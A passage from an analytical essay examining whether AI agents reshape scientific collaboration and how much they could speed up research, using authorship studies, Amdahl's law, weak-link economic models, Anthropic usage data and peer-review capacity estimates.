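The change also appeared among long-established scientists and those who had never published alone. Authors who published alone after 2022 stayed about as close to their earlier joint work as those who published with others, but covered a narrower range. Solo papers in general also shifted slightly towards computation. Matsui argues that people who had simply changed their interests would have moved further from their old subjects. (Matsui, the paper's only author, had help from Claude with the code and the English.)

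The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Most journal papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT came out, and its first version couldn't run an analysis. Help with writing is a more likely cause of the early change than help with statistics. The end of the pandemic may also have contributed. So may paper mills, since the rebound was largest among preprints, which don't require peer review. Among journals and conferences that the database covered throughout, the decline slowed sharply but didn't reverse. Solo papers also remain a small minority.

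Larger teams may have shrunk a little as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, searched papers from PLOS and Nature journals for word patterns typical of language models. They paired papers that had strong signs of AI writing with papers that didn't, choosing pairs from the same journal and discipline whose lead authors had similar records. The papers with strong signs of AI writing averaged 6.13 authors and the others 6.39, or about one fewer author for every four papers. In the Nature journals alone the gap was just as large, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded solo papers, so they would have missed any team that shrank to one person. They also cite a study by Hosseinioun and colleagues that points towards larger teams.

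People can also work together less while remaining coauthors. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that fewer members of a team now share each task and that members specialise more, mainly in newly formed teams. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found something similar in 137,120 papers that list what each author did. The average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025, mostly because coauthors shared fewer of them. A statistician and a biologist who used to go through the data together may now each do a separate part with an AI assistant.

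### Coauthors from other fields

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from the same study, which shows that partnerships between fields are growing faster than before. Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that 76.0% of papers in 2025 included a collaborator from another field, up from 70.1% in 2022. The average scientist's collaborators came from 5.2 fields, compared with 4.4 if the earlier trend had continued.

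AI's effect on collaboration is uncertain. Scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing had collaborators from more fields than other scientists did. Their lead grew after 2022, but it existed before ChatGPT. The range of fields they published in also depended less on the range of fields their collaborators came from, and that link weakened further after 2022. For example, a biologist in this group might publish in engineering without working with an engineer. These scientists seem to collaborate with people from more fields while needing them less, which is consistent with both predictions being partly right.

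AI writing in a paper is also weak evidence that scientists used AI to analyze their data, because many use a chatbot only to improve their English. Scientists in low- and middle-income countries where English isn't the main language, especially China, made one of the clearest moves into unfamiliar work. The language of the papers may have been a bigger obstacle for them than the statistics.

AlphaFold, the AI model that predicts protein shapes, allows a more direct test. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, compared 692 structural biologists who had published work using AlphaFold with 2,822 who hadn't, before and after 2020. Using AlphaFold raised the share of computer scientists among a biologist's collaborators by 0.48 percentage points, or about one extra computer scientist for every 200 collaborators. It had no clear effect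 on collaboration with other fields.

Even this small effect shrank between 2022 and 2024, as easier versions of AlphaFold appeared, including one that runs on a web page. Zhao and colleagues suggest that biologists needed computer scientists while AlphaFold was hard to run, and could later use it without them. Medical research on language models may have changed in a similar way. According to *Deciphering Scientific Collaboration in Biomedical LLM Research* (2025), computer scientists led almost all of it at first, mixed teams followed, and more recently people from outside computer science have led or co-led it.

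This counts against the strongest form of premise 4, because developers try to make agents as easy to use as possible. Partnerships that exist because AI is difficult to use probably won't last. Those based on knowledge of a subject should last longer, if Anthropic's figures are a guide, so a biologist is likely to stop working with programmers sooner than with ecologists. There is still little direct evidence. Matsui, Zhang and Zheng all had to infer the influence of AI from dates or writing style, and none could see who had used an agent to analyse data.

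### Whether data owners welcome strangers

An AI agent may find a promising dataset, but the people who collected it often decide whether a stranger can use it and how much help to give. They have several career reasons to limit both.

Preparing data for others takes a lot of work and earns little credit. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, mention a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months making nine files from a cancer imaging archive compatible. They argue that universities undervalue such work when they hire and grant tenure, even though a good dataset can support research for decades and most AI models are soon out of date. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, so they have an interest in the argument. Still, spending 300 hours on a paper will usually help a young scientist get hired more than spending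 them on preparing data.

Scientists may also share less data because they fear being scooped, which means that someone else publishes the result first. Suppose a neuroscientist records from mice for three years and plans four papers. If the neuroscientist releases the data with the first paper, another researcher working without an AI agent might need months to understand them, which gives the neuroscientist a head start on the other three. With an agent, that researcher might publish the second paper within weeks. Faster analysis therefore makes sharing riskier for the neuroscientist, who may keep the data private until all four papers are out.

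Many observatories deal with this by giving the team that proposed an observation exclusive use of the data for a limited time. This protects the team's head start, but everyone else has to wait for the data.

Credit is harder to arrange. A citation is easy for the stranger to give, but it counts for much less than authorship when the data's owner applies for a job. An offer of coauthorship gives the owner good reason to explain which trials to discard and what the odd column means, which could lead to the kind of partnership premise 4 predicts. But coauthorship also makes the owner responsible for an analysis that someone else's agent ran. An owner who gets one such offer a year can check the work properly, but with agents there might be twenty a month, and the owner would be wise to refuse most of them.

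Some of the offers will also be poor. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that predicts rainfall accurately only because it has learned the seasons, so it fails when the climate changes. Machine-learning researchers might count that accuracy as a success, but a climate scientist wants to know what makes it rain. After two or three proposals like that, a data owner may stop replying to researchers they don't know.

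People who maintain scientific software may benefit even less. An agent can install and use a package without the scientist ever learning its name. The maintainer then gets no citation, and no email from a puzzled user that might have led to a joint project. The missing citations should be fairly easy to fix, because the agent's code names the packages it loads and the data files it opens. Journals could require authors to cite them all and could check the list with a program. This would help maintainers' careers only if hiring committees started to count those citations.

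## How much faster science as a whole could go

Premise 5 is that science as a whole speeds up. An agent may take an afternoon to do an analysis that would take a student a month, but the student's project also includes reading, surgery, writing and a lot of waiting. The time saved on the whole project depends mostly on how much of it was analysis.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met this problem when they sped up one part of a program. The rest ran at its old pace, which limited how much faster the whole program could run. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law.

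Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and analysis takes a share p of it. If AI makes the analysis s times faster, the analysis takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

If analysis takes 30% of the project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37. If analysis becomes instant, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. A 100-day project would take 73 days in the first case and 70 in the second. Once agents are ten times faster than people, more speed can save at most three more days, so the lab would gain more from agents that make fewer mistakes.

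The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the rest of the project, as a doctoral student who does everything can. In a lab with separate specialists, faster analysis may help much more than the formula predicts if recordings are waiting to be analysed, or not at all if the analyst already keeps up. A student who analyses one experiment while the cells for the next one grow would save hours of work without finishing any sooner.

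### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each input, but labs can sometimes substitute one input for another. For example, a better analysis of data from 15 mice may reveal as much as a cruder analysis of data from 20. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as one input becomes easier to replace with the other.

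Write A for the amount of analysis, E for the amount of experimental work and σ for the elasticity. If the two tasks have equal weight, a standard formula for output is:

Output = [½ A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies:

Output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/E)

If A and E both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much analysis raises it to 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82. As A grows without limit, 1/A approaches 0 and output approaches 2, so unlimited progress in only one of the two tasks can at most double output.

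| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the analysis | Output with unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, the scarce task puts an upper limit on the overall speedup, so economists call this a weak-link model. The right value for science is uncertain and surely varies by field. An astronomer can often analyze old observations further instead of making a new one, but a drug company can't replace a clinical trial with more data analysis.

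The table also holds the amount of experimental work fixed. If analysis cost nothing, the lab could spend the analysts' wages on experiments. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, that would double E and raise output to 4 instead of 2. So the ceiling depends a lot on whether money and people can move to the slow task.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe what happens when economists apply weak links to a whole economy. Their chapter, *AI in Science*, shares its title with Google's study but is a separate work. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), automation does eventually speed up growth, but output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. People still do some of the tasks, those tasks improve slowly, and the rest of the economy needs them. (This is Chad Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge.)

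Jones also calculates that automating all cognitive work without limit would raise output by only 50%, because such work accounts for about a third of GDP. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, since 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) is 1.5. But these figures are for goods and services. A discovery may take decades to affect GDP, and some never do, so science could speed up well before the economy does.

For science itself, Agrawal and colleagues divide the work into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the stages together:

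New knowledge per year = (α × β × γ × δ) × existing knowledge × number of scientists

The four Greek letters stand for the stages in order. Because the formula multiplies them, output has no upper limit, and doubling the productivity of testing always doubles it. But low productivity at any one stage can also reduce output, even when the other stages are highly productive.

Analysis is only part of testing, so making it ten times faster doesn't raise δ tenfold. If analysis takes 30% of testing time, δ rises by a factor of 1.37. Suppose easier testing also makes scientists less careful about their questions, and α falls by 30%. The two changes multiply to 0.96, so the lab ends up slightly worse off.

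Agrawal and colleagues think AI has so far helped most with design, for example through AlphaFold. They assume some stages of research will need human judgement for about the next decade. They would call even a rise in long-run economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

### Changing the question

These calculations hold the mix of research constant, but scientists may change it. If questions about archived data become much easier to answer than laboratory questions, some scientists will switch to them.

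Suppose a laboratory question takes ten weeks, seven at the bench and three on analysis. An archive question also takes ten weeks, nine on analysis and one on choosing the question and checking the answer. In a 50-week year, a scientist can answer five questions of either kind. If an agent makes analysis ten times faster, a laboratory question takes 7.3 weeks and an archive question takes 1.9, so the scientist can answer about 7 laboratory questions or 26 archive questions a year. A scientist who moves from the laboratory to the archive therefore answers 5.3 times as many questions as before, compared with 1.37 times as many, by Amdahl's law, for one who stays in the laboratory.

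Whether science gains as much depends on how valuable the archive questions are. The table shows the total value of a year spent only on archive questions, with each laboratory question valued at 1.

| Value of one archive question | Value of the year's answers | Compared with laboratory work before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 2.6 times |
| 0.26 | 6.8 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 times |

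If an archive question has a value of 0.26, the scientist contributes as much to science by staying in the laboratory as by switching. Below that, switching is worse for science, though it may still help the scientist's career, because the number of papers rises fivefold in every row. Scientists do seem to face pressure to switch, since AI papers already cluster in topics with plentiful data. Archive questions will probably also become less valuable as people use up the best ones.

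Still, this reply to the weak-link model is a good one for fields with large archives that can help answer important open questions, as the Hubble archive can in astronomy. A cancer biologist who needs to know whether blocking a protein kills a tumour is less likely to find the answer in existing data.

A more radical version of the reply is that AI could change the stages themselves. In *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan to redesign the "factory floor" of science. Scientists would still decide what to measure, but much of the theory would be contained in AI models that people could partly interpret. Amdahl's law would not predict the effect of such a change well, because it assumes that the steps stay the same.

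Agrawal and colleagues find the vision enticing but see obstacles. Models that predict well often fail to capture the underlying causes. If scientists could understand only parts of a theory, they might also find it harder to choose the next question, which would be a loss in the stage model.

### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) replaces some of these invented numbers with estimates. The report, published on 5 November, combines usage records, a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) explains that the records cover 207,049 research sessions in August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 were in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code. All came from individual plans, so the records exclude universities and companies with their own contracts.

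A language model sorted the sessions using SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields, with estimates of how much time scientists spend on each task. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only the labels. In a test on 5,000 synthetic transcripts, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Results for broad kinds of work should be more reliable than results for single tasks.

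| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Analysis takes 27.6% of research time, so by Amdahl's law, making it instant would speed up the average project by a factor of 1.38, which is useful but far from revolutionary.

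The surveyed scientists ranked ideas first in importance for their results and data gathering second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). They use Claude relatively little for either. This doesn't support premise 2, although most respondents worked in the life and health sciences, where gathering data is often slow. The low figure for ideas may be partly an artefact, because someone can have an idea during a session that the classifier labels as analysis. In a separate sample from Claude Science, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, about the same as the share of research time spent on them.

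Anthropic also ranked the tasks by how well AI could do them. A language model compared the tasks in pairs, and Anthropic used the results to give each one a chess-style rating. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as their share of research time would predict, and in Claude Code about four times as often. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures in the lab.

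The ratings correlated strongly (0.78) with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error on problems with checkable results. But language models produced most of the measures in the study, so the correlation may partly reflect consistency among the models' outputs. The usage figures are better evidence because scientists decided for themselves whether Claude was worth using.

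Use also varied by field. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic's model estimates how much more research the same budget would buy. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (新智元, 2026) reports that the model assumes a researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent costs $30 an hour, but the agent needs only 0.2 hours to do an hour of human work. AI would therefore do $95 worth of human work for $6, about a sixteenth of the price.

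The first scenario assumes that all scientists make full use of today's AI capabilities. Anthropic used the survey to set five levels of AI involvement, from none of a task's human hours to all of them, and gave each task a level based on its rating. Under these assumptions, AI would take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. In the second scenario, AI does 75% of the non-physical work, and in the third it does all of it.

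| Field | Today's capability, full use | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Nearly 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

The ceiling of about 16 comes from the price of AI. If AI did everything at a sixteenth of the cost, the same budget would buy sixteen times as much. Halving the price of AI would double the ceiling.

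Physical work is only one of the obstacles. In the first scenario, the arts speed up by a factor of only 1.35, less than chemistry, because AI is still fairly weak at interpretation. In the third, they speed up about as much as statistics, because hardly any of their work is physical.

The middle column is higher than "75%" implies if taken literally. If AI did exactly three quarters of the hours at a sixteenth of the cost, Amdahl's law would give a gain of 3.4. A gain of nearly eight requires AI to do about 93% of the hours. Presumably 75% is the minimum for each task, and AI does all of the easier ones.

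The laboratory result depends on another assumption. Physical tasks take about 40% of research time in fields such as chemistry and biomedicine. With a fixed recipe, the gain from automating everything else would be:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/16) = 2.3

Anthropic's estimate of three to four is higher, which suggests that the model lets labs do more of whatever has become cheap and move money towards the bench. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a budget that can move freely, the weak-link formula becomes:

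1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × √(1/16))² = 3.3

That falls within the reported range. A chemist who can't replace any experiments with computer work should expect something closer to 2.3.

Anthropic describes these as scenarios, not forecasts, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that they don't fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of the hypotheses. For example, if a lab spends 30% of its budget on microscopes and reagents and still needs the same amount of them per project, its output on the same budget can't exceed about 3.3 times the current level, even if all labour becomes free.

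Checking matters even more. In the third scenario, nobody spends paid time checking the agent's non-physical work. If a researcher instead spends six minutes checking for each hour of human work the agent replaces, that costs $9.50 on top of the agent's $6, and the ceiling drops from 16 to about 6. Six minutes isn't a pessimistic guess, given how much of their saved time the scientists in Google's survey spent on checking.

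Saving money and working hours also doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for results. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and that each one settles only part of the question. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* concedes that many aspects of drug development have "more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with scientific capability.

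Many of the surveyed scientists expect the later scenarios to arrive soon. About 38% say AI already matches top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expect it to by 2030. About 40% think AI will be able to carry out whole projects independently by 2030, while 16% think it never will. Most respondents already used AI, so they may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

### An early result from AI research

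AI research offers a first check on the twofold figure, since most of the work happens on computers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, examined how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. According to 新智元, METR put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Claude.

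Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI has doubled the pace of progress from the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The estimate is close to the 1.96 that Anthropic's economic model gives for computer science. The match may be a coincidence, because METR looked at how fast AI models improve, while the economic model estimates how much research a fixed budget buys. Outsiders can't check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

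Even so, this is more useful evidence than a count of papers, because it concerns whether the field reached its goal sooner. The 新智元 article quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that ideas and computing power still hold them up, but code no longer does. A weak-link model would predict this. Few other fields could run the same check, because most have no agreed score for progress.

### Ten times faster at what?

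Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much more than a doubling. He predicted in a 2024 essay, which Agrawal and colleagues quote, that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's forecast implies a tenfold speed-up, so a typical project could take no more than a tenth of its original time. If physical work takes 40% of the time and everything else becomes instant, the speed-up is only 2.5. To reach ten, the physical work would also have to go four times faster, or each discovery would have to take a quarter as many experiments. Robots and better-chosen experiments could each supply part of this. For the forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to transform laboratory work as well as analysis, and faster data analysis alone gives little reason to believe it. Agrawal and colleagues add that AI companies' chief executives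 may be too optimistic, and that bold timelines help them raise money.

Andy Hall says that AI is already making academic research ten times more productive, about five times the gain in Anthropic's model for the most favourable fields today.

The two are easier to reconcile if Hall has in mind work like Claude's extension of the study of voting by mail. If a person would have needed eight weeks to do it, and checking Claude's version took four days, the gain would be tenfold. But Hall had already chosen the question and method, and the data were public, whereas a new study needs more of the work that AI speeds up less.

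In describing the production-progress paradox, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the number of papers from scientific progress, so they could accept Hall's figure and still deny that science has sped up. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring different things.

| Who | What counts as output | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Advances in biology and medicine | About 10 times, with powerful AI |
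| Andy Hall | Completed academic research | 10 times already |
| Anthropic's model | Research that a fixed budget buys | About 1.4 to 2 times now, up to 16 later |
| Jones and Tonetti | Goods and services | 4% after 20 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Scientific progress | Possibly none |

Most scientists seem to expect faster work to bring faster discovery. Liao and colleagues asked participants in the OpenAI study why AI would raise the rate of discovery in their field, and the most common answer was that research tasks would take less time. Whether saving time on tasks is enough to speed up discovery depends on what other scientists can do with the results.

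### Who reads the papers

Peer review gives a rough idea of how much a field can absorb. Suppose each scientist spends 200 working days a year writing two papers and reviewing other people's. Each paper needs three reviews, and each review takes a day. The average scientist then spends 6 days a year reviewing and 97 days writing each paper.

If AI halves the time to produce a paper, review barely limits output. Each paper takes 48.5 days plus three days of other people's reviewing, so output rises 1.94-fold instead of doubling. If AI makes papers sixteen times faster to produce, each takes about 6 days plus the same three days of review. Output then rises only 11-fold, and the average scientist spends a third of the year reviewing. The gain is smaller still if scientists refuse to review that much, as they probably would.

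Reading is a tighter limit. In a field of 1,000 such scientists, the number of papers would grow from 2,000 to about 22,000 a year. The share of the field's work seen by someone who reads 200 papers a year would fall from a tenth to less than a hundredth. If the extra papers are as good as the old ones, each scientist could at least choose better ones to read. But if many are false, as happens when people test unlikely hypotheses, scientists would also have to spend time finding the good ones.

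Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, report that AI-generated manuscripts are already arriving faster than people can review them. Several of the team helped build the AI system Denario, and they expect AI to let scientists explore far more hypotheses. But they also fear a "mediocrity collapse", in which agents produce wrong results quickly, tired reviewers let some through, and later papers and AI models rely on them as established findings. Introducing a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that quick research, while it should make discovery easier, could also clog the scholarly record and widen the gap between well-funded researchers and the rest.

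AI could do some of the reviewing. If agents cut a review from a day to about an hour (an eighth of a day), the sixteenfold field in the example would reach about 15 times its old output instead of 11. Agents can already rerun code and catch invented numbers, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. Judging whether a result matters is harder to hand over to them. Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI systems used naively to evaluate papers and grants may favour those that resemble past work. A physicist's paper about family trees might pass every check on its calculations and still get a low score because the reviewing agent had seen few papers like it.
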